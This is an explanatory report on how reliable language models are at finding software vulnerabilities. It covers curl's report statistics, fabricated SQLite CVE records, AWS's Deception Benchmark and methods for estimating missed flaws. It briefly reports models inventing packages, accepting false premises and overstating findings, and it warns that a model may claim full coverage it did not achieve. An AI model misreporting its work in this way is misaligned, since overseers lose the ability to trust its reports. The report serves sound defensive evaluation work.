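How often models invent packages depends heavily on the wording of the request. Raj and Sahu found that models running on a user's own computer invented packages in up to 10% of cases on routine requests, but in 40% to 73% on requests designed as bait. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with an npm package that did not exist, and 16 of 17 models accepted the premise. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in that study attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft. That package was supposed to remove dangerous code from text that users submit, a repair that a security report might recommend. If an early draft contains an invented package name, another model that expands the draft can therefore add installation instructions,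 documentation and a reputable publisher for it.

### Reports to curl, 2024 to 2026

Curl's maintainers decide which vulnerability reports from outsiders are real, so their figures are a rare record of false findings over time. For years, the project paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that connects researchers with software owners. Stenberg told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports*, that the team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but under 5% from 2025. He said bad reports used to be easy to recognise, but the new ones were long, detailed and plausible at first. When he asked a reporter a question, the reporter often pasted it into a chat model and sent back the answer.

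The number of reports also rose, from 86 in 2024 to 140 by 28 November 2025, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. At that pace, 2025 would have ended with about 154 reports, fewer than eight of them real. In 2024, about 13 reports (15%) were real. Had that number stayed the same in 2025, the confirmed share would still have been about 8%, so the increase in bad reports may not explain the whole fall. With numbers this small, chance could account for the difference.

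In the first weeks of 2026, the team reviewed 20 submissions, including seven that arrived within 16 hours and contained no vulnerability. Curl ended the rewards at the end of January and moved its reporting to GitHub. *curl up 2026* (2026) describes the move as a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In an email on 13 March, Stenberg wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of payment.

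In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15–16%, even though reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate. These figures imply 45 to 50 real vulnerabilities a year, which fits his forecast of close to 50 for 2026. Almost every report now involved AI. Willison (2026) quotes him that month calling many of the reports "really good" and saying he spent hours a day on them.

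In posts from late 2026, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes made-up reports as "practically gone" since spring. He doesn't count those that remain, but he called only one of the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November completely wrong. Reports now often include a working reproducer, which used to be difficult for researchers to produce. About 43% of reports earlier in the year described an ordinary bug. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities is similar to that of 2024, but the rest are now much more likely to describe a real problem.

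Better models are probably the main reason for the change. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all recently stopped paying rewards. But his poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change had more reason to answer. Ending the rewards may also have discouraged people from submitting unchecked model output for money. Because curl removed the rewards and changed platforms twice within a few weeks, while models were also improving, its figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

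Curl is also unusual because its code is public and has had decades of scrutiny, and a small team handles every report. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that many other programmes have a different experience, partly because they pay for staff and software to filter reports first. HackerOne sells such services, so it has an interest in that comparison. Curl's figures also don't measure how often models invent things, because reporters can discard bad output before submitting a report. A team that runs a model on its own payment service sees the unfiltered output, and may find more invented findings in it than curl's maintainers now see.

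### The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026

A batch of made-up reports entered the public vulnerability databases months after such reports had largely stopped reaching curl. Most concerned SQLite, a small database engine built into many applications. The episode lasted about a week.

A new GitHub account published 55 advisories, which are public descriptions of vulnerabilities. They named functions and line numbers, and the SQLite advisories that researchers later tested included inputs that supposedly triggered each flaw. MITRE then issued CVE numbers for some of them and published records that linked back to the advisories. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a study by the software security company JFrog, notes that anyone can use MITRE's public form to submit a description and propose a severity score, without real identity checks. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected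 CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that most organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's code trust the person who asks, and often lack the money, software or details to test the claim themselves.

The flaws received official severity scores, though nobody had to reproduce them first. According to Berger, the NVD quickly rated them as critical, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) agreed. Of the six records Berger examined in detail, three had critical scores and three had high ones. The software company Red Hat gave one of the six the maximum score of 10.0, then reduced it to 7.6.

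On 29 July, security analysts began writing to Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, about the records. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), Hipp reported that there were many dozens of them and that a random sample had turned up no valid ones. JFrog's researchers published their tests the next day. They compared each claim with SQLite's source code for the versions named in the advisories, compiled the program in an isolated environment, and ran the supplied inputs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. All six advisories claimed a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

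| Record | Score | What the source code showed | Result of the supplied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The named function was not in version 3.41.0 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The file supposedly repaired in 3.51.3 had not changed | Rejected as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines were a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The named function was not in version 3.41.0 | Rejected as malformed data |
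| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The advisory cited line 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines | Rejected as malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function took different arguments, and the next line cleared the pointer | Ran normally |

Two of the missing functions do exist in later versions of SQLite. A reviewer who searched only the newest code would have found both names and might have taken them as support for the claim. The quick check for a function must therefore include the version.

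Berger judged 54 of the 55 advisories to be complete fabrications and found a real bug in the remaining one. The published evidence is very strong for the six SQLite records in the table, but Berger does not give the tests behind the verdicts on the others. A language model probably wrote the advisories, but Berger's evidence for this includes the result of an AI-text detector, and such tools make mistakes. Nobody has established why the account published them.

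MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to Coopersmith. On 4 August, Hipp confirmed that the false records had been removed and said that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers about them.

### Faithful citations of false records

Suppose the payment service uses SQLite 3.41.0, and its assessment team runs a new scan on 29 July. The scanner compares the version number with the public records and raises an alert for CVE-2026-51302, which describes a vulnerability that does not exist. The model retrieves the record, copies its description and score accurately, and recommends an urgent repair. The finding is false, even though every sentence in it has a correctly cited source.

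The model has not hallucinated in this case, because the record it was given supports its finding. A reviewer who checks only for that support would approve the finding. The reviewer also has to ask how the record's author knew that the flaw was real, and the earliest traceable source is an advisory from an unknown account.

Agreement between sources can make the error harder to notice. The model might cite the advisory, the CVE record, the NVD entry and Red Hat's score as four pieces of evidence. If four independent sources were each wrong one time in ten, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If the other three rely on the first, an error in the first makes all four wrong, which happens one time in ten. A reviewer should find out which sources tested the software before counting them.

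An agent may even try to repair the flaw. Berger warns that it might search for a function that does not exist, then write a patch or recommend changes based on imaginary code. But a model can also help expose false records. Hipp was told that the Linux company SUSE had run many of the SQLite records through Claude, which flagged them as fabricated. He gives no figures, so this does not show how reliably a model can detect false records.

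For a new record from an unfamiliar source, Berger recommends looking for confirmation from the software's maintainers, a link to the change that fixed the flaw, and consistent version details. In the SQLite case, the maintainers' list of vulnerabilities contained none of the claims. Such a list can also omit a real flaw that the maintainers have not yet examined, so an absence is a reason to test the claim before rejecting it. Hipp told readers they could probably assume new SQLite records were fake. That was reasonable during the flood of fake records, but as a permanent rule it would cause readers to miss real vulnerabilities. MITRE's bulk rejection carried a similar risk, because one of the 55 advisories described a real bug.

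The same problem arises in document reviews. A supplier may use a language model to complete a security questionnaire, and the model may write that the company tests its backups every month. An assessor's model can quote that answer accurately and mark the requirement as met, but the answer, like a written policy, does not confirm that the tests took place. That would require something like the dated log of a restored backup.

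## Harmless flaws reported as vulnerabilities

A finding can pass every check described in the last section and still be wrong. The function exists, the line number is right and the supplied input has the effect the model described, but no attacker gains anything from it. A reviewer can often reject an invented function with a quick search, but has to understand the surrounding code and how the company runs it to reject a harmless flaw.

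### Accurate evidence and a wrong conclusion

The model often recognises a dangerous pattern but overlooks whatever makes it harmless. *The state of AI for security*, a September 2026 post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a web page that uses text from a visitor in a database query. If a program pastes the text straight into the query, an attacker can type database commands and read other people's records, which is called SQL injection. The program in the example resembles this well-known vulnerability, but it sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command and the attack fails.

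In other cases, the model describes a sequence of events that cannot happen. The text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for Haiku, a less common operating system. Any working copy of Vim contains only one of them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that matched the first of two consecutive calls to this function to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, then based its warning on that impossible combination.

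The model can also misjudge a flaw's consequences. It may call an ordinary bug a vulnerability, as with the crash that only the payment company's accountant can cause. Or it may find a real vulnerability but give it a severity rating far too high for what an attacker could achieve.

### The Deception Benchmark

AWS's Deception Benchmark tests whether a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code that looks vulnerable. It has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages and covers more than 70 types of weakness. AWS generated the samples instead of copying them from public projects, so a model should not know the answers from its training. AWS tried the samples on leading models, made them harder, and dropped those that the models still got right easily.

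Only 9,695 of the samples count towards a model's score. AWS mixes in the other 5,127 without scoring them and keeps the answers secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a tool to the test. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small repair. In the remaining 2,707, whether an attack works depends on the code's surroundings.

Several reviewers checked each answer without seeing one another's verdicts. When they could not resolve a disagreement, AWS moved the sample to the unscored group and did not correct its answer. People then reviewed 100 random scored samples and found no errors. With a check of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but this is small compared with the models' own errors. Removing disputed samples also leaves the test with fewer debatable cases than real code has.

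AWS gave 12 models from five companies two versions of the task. In one, the models had to say directly whether the code was vulnerable or safe, and in the other they had to prove that an attacker could exploit it.

| Model | Prompt | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
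| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |

With the direct prompt, no model missed more than 5.2% of the vulnerable samples, but the 12 models flagged between 41.5% and 99.0% of the safe ones. Asking for proof lowered every model's false positive rate by 17 to 74 percentage points but raised the share of missed vulnerabilities to between 7% and 44%. AWS's minimum standard for production use is a rate below 10% on both measures, which no model met with either prompt.

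Adding the rates of false alarms and missed vulnerabilities helps distinguish better judgement from greater caution. A model that guessed without reading the code would total about 100%, however often it answered "vulnerable". GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers totalled 93.4%, only slightly better than guessing. Asking for proof cut GPT-5.4's total from 82.5% to 43.7%, a large improvement in judgement. Opus 5's total fell only from 46.7% to 41.7%, so asking it for proof mostly replaced false alarms with missed vulnerabilities.

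The ranking of models is less reliable than the general pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but did worse overall with both prompts. When asked for proof, it was also less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model. The test design may explain some of this, because AWS dropped samples that leading models found easy, which counts against the models it used to choose them and probably against closely related ones.

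### Protection outside the code

Suppose the payment service lets shops supply the web address of a logo for their receipts, and a program downloads the logo. An attacker could instead supply the address of the company's internal refund server. The program would then send that server a request that the attacker could not send from outside. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

The company runs its programs with Kubernetes, software that starts and connects programs across many machines. A Kubernetes Network Policy file limits which connections a program may make. If the policy allows the download program to connect only to the host that stores shop logos, its request never reaches the refund server.

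In the 2,707 samples about surroundings, the model receives the code together with details of its deployment, such as a Network Policy or an access rule that stops users from gaining extra privileges. It has to notice the safeguard, confirm that it covers this program and this kind of connection, and conclude that the attack fails. The attack may succeed against the same code in a different deployment.

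AWS reports that the models did worse on these samples than on the others, flagging the code and ignoring the policy next to it. Its announcement gives no separate error rates for these samples. Better retrieval would not have prevented the mistakes, because the models had already received the policy.

The correct verdict also depends on whose system the team is assessing. For the payment company, the download program is not vulnerable while the policy is active. A supplier that sells the same program cannot assume that every customer has such a policy, so the code may well contain a vulnerability for the supplier. The payment company should still give the policy as its reason for rejecting the finding, because someone may later change the policy.

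### Limits of the benchmark

AWS chose the samples because they are hard, so the error rates do not describe everyday code. Each model also had to answer in a single pass and could not open other files, run the program or try an attack. The 12 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that the same post mentions.

AWS argues that extra steps may not help much, because a working attack proves that code is vulnerable but no comparable test proves that it is safe, and a model that asks itself the same question again draws on the same understanding. This is a fair warning about repeated questioning, but an agent can also gather new evidence, for example by looking up an unfamiliar function or finding that its planned attack fails. AWS did not test such systems, so the benchmark doesn't show how much better they would do.

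AWS has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services and its post advises customers to ask vendors how their products perform on tasks like these. But its own model, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, did poorly on the benchmark, wrongly flagging 89.2% of the safe samples when asked directly and 45.2% when asked for proof. Other companies can also download the samples and submit their tools' answers for scoring.

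### Precision when few places are vulnerable

As in the first section's example, precision, the share of findings that are correct, depends on how common vulnerabilities are as well as on the two error rates. Suppose a team asks Opus 5 about 1,000 places in the payment service's code, 50 of which are vulnerable, and the model's error rates are the same as in the benchmark. With the direct prompt, it would flag 94.8% of the 50 vulnerable places and 41.5% of the 950 safe ones.

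| | Direct prompt | Proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable places flagged, of 50 | 47 | 42 |
| Safe places flagged, of 950 | 394 | 237 |
| Precision | 11% | 15% |

With either prompt, most of the findings would be false. When asked for proof, GPT-5.4 would have a precision of 26% but miss about 17 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Even a tool that just met AWS's standard, with both error rates at 10%, would produce 95 false findings and 45 correct ones, a precision of 32%.

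The benchmark gives a much more favourable impression because roughly 52% of its samples are vulnerable, judging by the published accuracy figures. At that share, Opus 5's precision is 71% with the direct prompt and 78% with the other.

Real code should give different values again, mainly because most safe code does not look dangerous. A function that formats a date gives a model little reason to report a vulnerability, whereas AWS designed every safe sample to look suspicious. If only 100 of the 950 safe places were as misleading as those in the benchmark, and Opus 5 wrongly flagged just 1% of the other 850, the direct prompt would produce about 50 false findings instead of 394, and precision would rise to 49%. These assumptions are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the mix of safe code.

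Other differences may lower precision. In a real project, the model may never receive the relevant file, so it can miss more vulnerabilities than in the benchmark. The share of vulnerable places may also be well below 5%. If it were 1% and the error rates matched the benchmark's, Opus 5's precision with the direct prompt would be about 2%.

The benchmark's rates are probably more informative for alert triage than for a review of every file. A scanner has already selected code that looks suspicious, so the safe items are more like AWS's samples. Real vulnerabilities may also make up a larger share of the alerts. If that share were 20%, Opus 5's precision would be 36% with the direct prompt and 46% with the request for proof. A team can estimate these values for its own code by having people check a random sample of alerts, including some that the model called safe.

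### Warnings on whole projects

In a study of tools that search complete projects, Li and colleagues compared five specialised tools built around language models, four traditional scanners, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The tools first searched for 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java code. Claude Code found the most, 192, followed by Codex with 165.

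The researchers then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, without knowing which vulnerabilities the code contained. They took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in total, and classed 5,896 (92%) as false.

Results vary widely around that average. In the table, "share false" is one minus precision, and a dash means the tool did not cover the language.

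| Tool | Warnings produced | Share false, C and C++ | Share false, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 74% | 82% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 268 | – | 79% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 2,789 | – | 98% |
| CodeQL, a traditional scanner | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |

Codex did far better than one might expect from AWS's single-pass figures. About 35 of its 44 warnings were correct, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. The two agents used different models and methods, so the study does not isolate the reason. Li and colleagues point out that Codex made 32 tool calls, such as file searches, per warning, while Claude Code made 21. But Codex made fewer tool calls overall, and its figure per warning is higher because it reported fewer warnings. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Codex examined each suspicion more thoroughly.

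A stronger model sometimes lowered the share of warnings that were false. IRIS uses a language model to identify potentially dangerous operations, runs CodeQL to search for routes by which an attacker's data could reach them, and then asks the model to review the results. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 cut the number of warnings from IRIS by about 90% and lowered the false share from 98% to 79%. For two other specialised tools, RepoAudit and KNighter, the false share rose after a similar upgrade. Li and colleagues conclude that a tool's fixed procedure can limit how much it gains from a better model.

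Codex judged which warnings were true, because checking thousands of them by hand would have taken too long. Researchers reviewed 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94%, or an estimated 98% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Even at 98%, more than 100 of the 6,442 verdicts would be wrong, which is a lot compared with the 546 warnings Codex accepted as true.

Codex also judged its own 44 warnings. The researchers sampled up to five accepted and five rejected warnings per tool and project. That sample should have included all 44, which limits the scope for favouritism. However, the study tested each set-up only once, and five of the 24 projects were parts of the Linux kernel.

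### Why the warnings were false

Two researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand and drew up a list of categories of causes. Codex then assigned a main cause to each of the 5,896 false warnings. Researchers agreed with 88% of the 425 assignments they checked. The table adds up the published counts for each tool and combines two categories for paths that cannot execute.

| Main cause | Language-model tools and agents | Traditional scanners |
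|---|---|---|
| Harmless operation treated as dangerous | 3,008 (75%) | 726 (38%) |
| Missing context from other functions or files | 330 (8%) | 531 (28%) |
| Protective step overlooked | 362 (9%) | 181 (10%) |
| Path that cannot execute | 238 (6%) | 410 (22%) |
| Other | 70 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Total | 4,008 | 1,888 |

The largest group of warnings comes from mistakes about what an operation does. IRIS, for example, treated a standard Java command that stores a value in a table as a place where an attacker's data could do harm, so every path from outside data to that command could produce a warning. IRIS with GPT-4, an old model, accounts for 1,640 of the 3,008 warnings in this group. Without it, the group's share among the language-model tools falls from 75% to 64%.

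The counting method also favours this cause. Each warning received only one label, and the researchers' instructions put misjudged operations first. A warning therefore counted only as a misjudged operation even if the tool had also overlooked a protective check.

Missing context was a smaller cause of false warnings for the language-model tools than for the scanners, but it accounted for 20 of Claude Code's 103. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a Linux function could reserve memory, hit an error and return without releasing it. The calling function released the memory afterwards, so there was no leak.

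Knowing a project's conventions can matter just as much. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about GPAC, a multimedia project, and 4,827 came from one programming habit. Certain GPAC functions never return an empty result when used as intended, so the code that calls them does not check for one. CodeQL reported each missing check separately. A reviewer who notices such a pattern can confirm the convention and then reject the warnings as a group, but must watch for calls that break the convention.

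A second model may remove some false findings if its only task is to disprove them. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes an automated system that Joseph Thacker and a colleague built to find vulnerabilities for rewards. Adding such a checker cut the system's false positives from 80% to 60%. The newsletter does not define these percentages, but they are probably the share of findings that were false. If the checker kept every real finding, it must have removed 50 of every 80 false ones, leaving three false findings for every two real ones. It may also have rejected some real vulnerabilities, which the percentages would not show.

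### Anthropic's scanner and curl, November 2026

In late October 2026, the curl project joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. The scanner also found 23 flaws that it classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers had not yet examined these when Stenberg published *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

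According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have replaced curl's correct method with a worse one, creating the vulnerability it described. A team that lets an agent apply proposed fixes without review could introduce a flaw in the same way.

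Of the 45 reports in the batch, 5 (11%) described vulnerabilities and 36 (80%) described ordinary bugs, so 41 (91%) identified something to fix. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they far too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. The share of ordinary bugs was nearly twice that in the reports curl had received earlier in 2026, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

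The scanner's 11% precision is partly a result of curl's stricter policy. The maintainers had been gradually raising the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now class more of the improbable problems as bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, though Stenberg does not estimate how many. If ten had, the scanner's precision would have been 33%.

Curl's maintainers had practical reasons for the change. Stenberg writes that AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the effect occurs every time and a developer would notice it immediately. Publishing a CVE record for such a problem creates work for the maintainers and everyone who has to respond to it, without protecting any users. However, the maintainers cannot ignore all low-severity reports,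 because the CVE programme allows appeals and another organisation could assign a CVE number.

Stenberg says that such reports still help to improve curl. A few of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, although most needed further human work. But the problems were largely theoretical, and he suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were equally trivial. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

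One batch is also too little evidence to judge the scanner as a whole. In September, an Anthropic researcher had used it to find CVE-2026-92392, which Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, well above his April forecast. AI tools have therefore contributed to many real discoveries despite a high share of harmless findings.

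### Severity set too high

The scanner rated 44 of the 45 claims about curl as low severity and one as medium, which the maintainers reduced to low. Most of the exaggeration came from classifying bugs as vulnerabilities, not from the severity ratings.

Vulnerability reports to curl tend to overstate severity. Over the last few years, the maintainers could quickly place more than 90% of all submissions below high severity, and Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem. He finds that human reporters also struggle to judge severity, so the problem is not limited to AI.

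One likely source of error is rating a flaw by the worst result its type can have. CVE-2026-92392 is a use-after-free flaw, which at worst could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer that uses curl. A model that considered only this outcome might rate the flaw critical. But the victim would have to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, and the server would need a valid certificate. The attacker would also need to know the victim's type of processor and fit the harmful data into about 23 bytes. The program would have to reserve memory in a particular order, which varies between systems. The maintainers judged a crash much more likely than a successful attack and rated the flaw high instead of critical.

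An assessment team has to add facts that curl's maintainers cannot know. Suppose the payment service uses the vulnerable version only to upload a daily file to its bank. An attacker would have to control or impersonate the bank's server, so the company could reasonably keep payments running and install the fix within days. But if shops can choose the address that receives the upload, an attacker can open a shop account and supply a malicious server. The fix is then more urgent, although the software version and CVE record are the same.

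A short written explanation can expose an inflated rating. Stenberg asks reporters to begin by describing the problem and the harm it causes in a few sentences of their own words, and says that anyone who cannot do this does not yet understand the flaw. He also tells them to read the documentation, because behaviour it describes is probably not a vulnerability. A reviewer can test a model's finding the same way by writing down who the attacker is, what access they already have and what the attack would add. An attack that requires being an administrator of the payment service, for example, may add nothing.

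Even accurate severity ratings can be a poor filter. A team that examined only findings rated medium or above would have opened one of the scanner's 45 reports and missed four of the five vulnerabilities that curl confirmed.

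## Vulnerabilities and systems the assessment misses

An empty list of findings may mean that the system is safe or that the search was poor. In July 2026, for example, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so that they could rest. They received almost none that month, which has no bearing on how safe curl was.

Suppose there is an even chance that the payment service's refund code contains a serious vulnerability, and that the assessment would find it 60% of the time. If *q* is the chance before the assessment and *r* the chance of detection, then after a clean result the chance that the code is vulnerable is

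*q* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q* × *r*) = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 29%.

The clean result lowers the chance from 50% to 29%. But if the model read only half of the refund code, *r* falls to 0.3 and the chance is still 41%. If the refund code was never in scope, the chance stays at 50%. To interpret "no findings", a reader needs to know how much the team examined and how well it searched.

### Four nested sets

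Everything the organisation runs is the largest set. Within it are the systems in scope, within those the parts that the assessment actually examined, and within those the places where it found something. A coverage record lists all four, so that a reader can see where each one stops. For the payment company it might look like this:

| What the company runs | In scope | Examined | Left out, and why | Confirmed findings |
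|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code, 1,200 files | 1,200 | 1,040 | 110 generated files not indexed, 50 files never opened | 7 |
| Policies, 80 documents | 80 | 76 | Four scanned images without text | 2 |
| Cloud account, 40 groups of settings | 40 | 31 | No permission to read nine | 3 |
| Contractor's refund server | None | None | Missing from the inventory | Not examined |
| Mobile app for shops | None | None | The company excluded it to save money | Not examined |

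The last column lists the refund server as "not examined" because a zero would look like a clean result. The fourth column shows the in-scope material that was lost, traced through the logs in an earlier section.

The first column is the hardest to complete, because a company cannot list a system it has forgotten. The team can compare the inventory with the company's domain names, cloud bills and supplier invoices, and search the code for addresses. In this example, the team learned of the refund server only because the payment code sends requests to it. The server is still out of scope, so the team may not test it without permission, but the company can now decide whether to add it.

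The percentage of files opened can be misleading. The model opened 87% of the payment code, but the 50 files it never opened might include the login. Opening a file also doesn't mean it was examined for every type of flaw. A model that read the download function while looking for database attacks may not have checked who is allowed to download what. The record should therefore include the types of flaw the team searched for. Its list of opened files should come from the tool's logs, because a model's statement that it covered everything may be wrong.

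### Different findings from identical runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random. A small difference early in an agent's run can change which file it opens next and everything it reads afterwards, so two runs with the same instructions on the same snapshot can produce different findings.

If each of *n* runs independently finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, the probability that at least one run finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

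| Chance of finding the flaw in one run | In 3 runs | In 10 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 99% | 5 |
| 8% | 22% | 57% | 28 |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 114 |

Repeating the assessment helps greatly with flaws of moderate difficulty but hardly at all with the rarest. The 8% in the table is a real value, the rate at which a reasoning model reported a known vulnerability in a test by Sean Heelan, cited in Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025).

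A team might stop when a run finds nothing new. Suppose the code contains ten flaws that each run finds 40% of the time and ten that each run finds 2% of the time. After ten runs, the team would on average have found nearly all of the easier flaws and about two of the harder ones. The eleventh run would have an 83% chance of finding nothing new, with about eight flaws still undiscovered.

Semgrep, which sells code scanners, demonstrated this variation clearly in an early study. Its researchers asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini to search 11 large open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines. They used a separate prompt for each of six types of flaw, then checked all 445 findings by hand.

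| | Findings | Real vulnerabilities | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 330 | 46 | 14% |
| Codex | 115 | 21 | 18% |

Semgrep calls the last column the "true positive rate", a name that often means recall, which the experiment did not measure.

Claude Code and Codex did better on different types of vulnerability. Claude Code did best at finding missing permission checks that let a user see somebody else's record by changing a number in a request. Of its 59 findings of this type, 13 were real, while all five of Codex's were false. Codex did better at finding file names that lead to forbidden folders, where eight of its 17 findings were real, compared with five of Claude Code's 36.

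The researchers ran Claude Code's search for missing permission checks three times on each of three of the applications. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. On another, only the first run reported a missing check on searches. Semgrep suspects that the agent lost details whenever it summarised its own notes to save space. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and random choices could produce some of the variation.

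The experiment also shows that what a review finds depends on what the tool is asked to look for. In the main test, Claude Code found ten real missing permission checks in one application, with no false findings of that type. The researchers then ran Claude Code's general security review command on the whole of that application and two others. It reported only one flaw across all three, which was not a missing permission check. Anthropic designed the command to review recent code changes, not whole codebases, but a company that used it on its whole codebase might well have taken the short list as a sign that its code was secure.

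Semgrep's precision figures for these agents no longer describe current tools. As the last section explained, Codex with GPT-5.4 had a precision of about 80% on complete projects in 2026. Missed flaws have been a more persistent problem. In the Antaeus experiment of 2026, the best set-up missed 15 of 35 vulnerabilities after three runs. If each run had a 40% chance of finding each flaw, three runs should have missed about eight. At least some of the flaws were therefore much harder to find than this assumes.

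Variation between runs also causes problems after the assessment. Semgrep points out that many vulnerability-tracking systems treat a finding as fixed once it no longer appears in a new scan. With a language model, the new run may have missed a flaw that is still there. When a later run finds it again, the system opens a second ticket for the same flaw. The payment company should close a finding only after somebody has checked the code.

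### Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain

The overlap between two runs gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose one run on the payment service leads to 20 confirmed vulnerabilities and another leads to 15, with ten in common. The second run found ten of the 20 that the first had found, so its recall appears to be about 50%. If the 15 it found are half of the total, the total is 30. In general, the estimate is

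total = (found by run A × found by run B) / found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the runs found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different vulnerabilities, so about five remain unseen. Chance matters a good deal with such small numbers. A version of the formula corrected for small samples gives a total of 29.5, plus or minus about seven, so between zero and about 11 could remain unseen.

Both runs must examine the same snapshot, and the team must confirm the findings before counting them. If one run reports false vulnerabilities that the other does not, the overlap looks too small and the estimate rises. The team also has to recognise when two differently worded findings describe the same flaw.

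A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the runs are independent and all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. Suppose the payment service has ten more vulnerabilities in the 110 generated files that the search tool never indexed. Neither run can find them, so the counts remain 20, 15 and 10 and the estimate remains 30. The true total is 40, with 15 unseen instead of five. More runs with the same index would not reveal the error.

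Differences in difficulty have a similar effect even when the runs read every file. Take 40 vulnerabilities, 20 of which each run finds 80% of the time and 20 of which it finds 10% of the time. On average:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each run | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both runs | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Found by at least one run | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |

Seventeen vulnerabilities remain, but the formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 in total, which implies that only two do. The estimate is too low because both runs keep finding the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap large. Semgrep's researchers saw something similar when they repeated a prompt many times and the answers eventually returned to the same findings.

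Two runs of the same model are likely to miss many of the same vulnerabilities, so the team should treat the estimate as a minimum. The team can reduce this problem by using another model, another way of retrieving files or a human tester for the second search. But if the searches specialise in different types of flaw, they will find fewer of the same vulnerabilities and the estimate will be too high. If the two runs had found only two vulnerabilities in common, for example, the formula would have given a total of 150.

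A team can also plant known flaws in a copy of the code. If the model finds seven of ten planted permission errors, its recall for such errors is probably near 70%. This figure may be too high because planted flaws tend to be simpler than real ones, but the method can expose a failure that two runs share. For example, if the index omits generated files, a flaw planted in one would go undetected in every run, which would give the team a reason to check the index.

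### Real findings lost to filters

Models produce so many false findings that teams often add a filter, usually another model that selects which findings a person sees, but any such filter can also reject real findings.

In the first section's example, the model flagged 60 of the payment service's files, of which 24 were vulnerable. A filter that removes 90% of the false findings and 10% of the real ones would leave about four false findings and 22 real ones. Precision would rise from 40% to about 86%, but recall would fall from 80% to about 72%. Reviewers would see the improvement in every report but would not notice the two or so vulnerabilities the filter removed.

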